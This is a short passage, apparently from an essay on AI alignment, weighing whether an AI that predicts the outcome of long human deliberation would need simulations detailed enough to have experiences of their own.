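The objection is weaker if nobody lives through the reruns. An AI that only estimates how a deliberation would turn out might not need to simulate anyone in detail. But predicting what a person would conclude after a hundred years of argument could require a model so detailed that it has experiences of its own, and nobody knows how much detail that takes.
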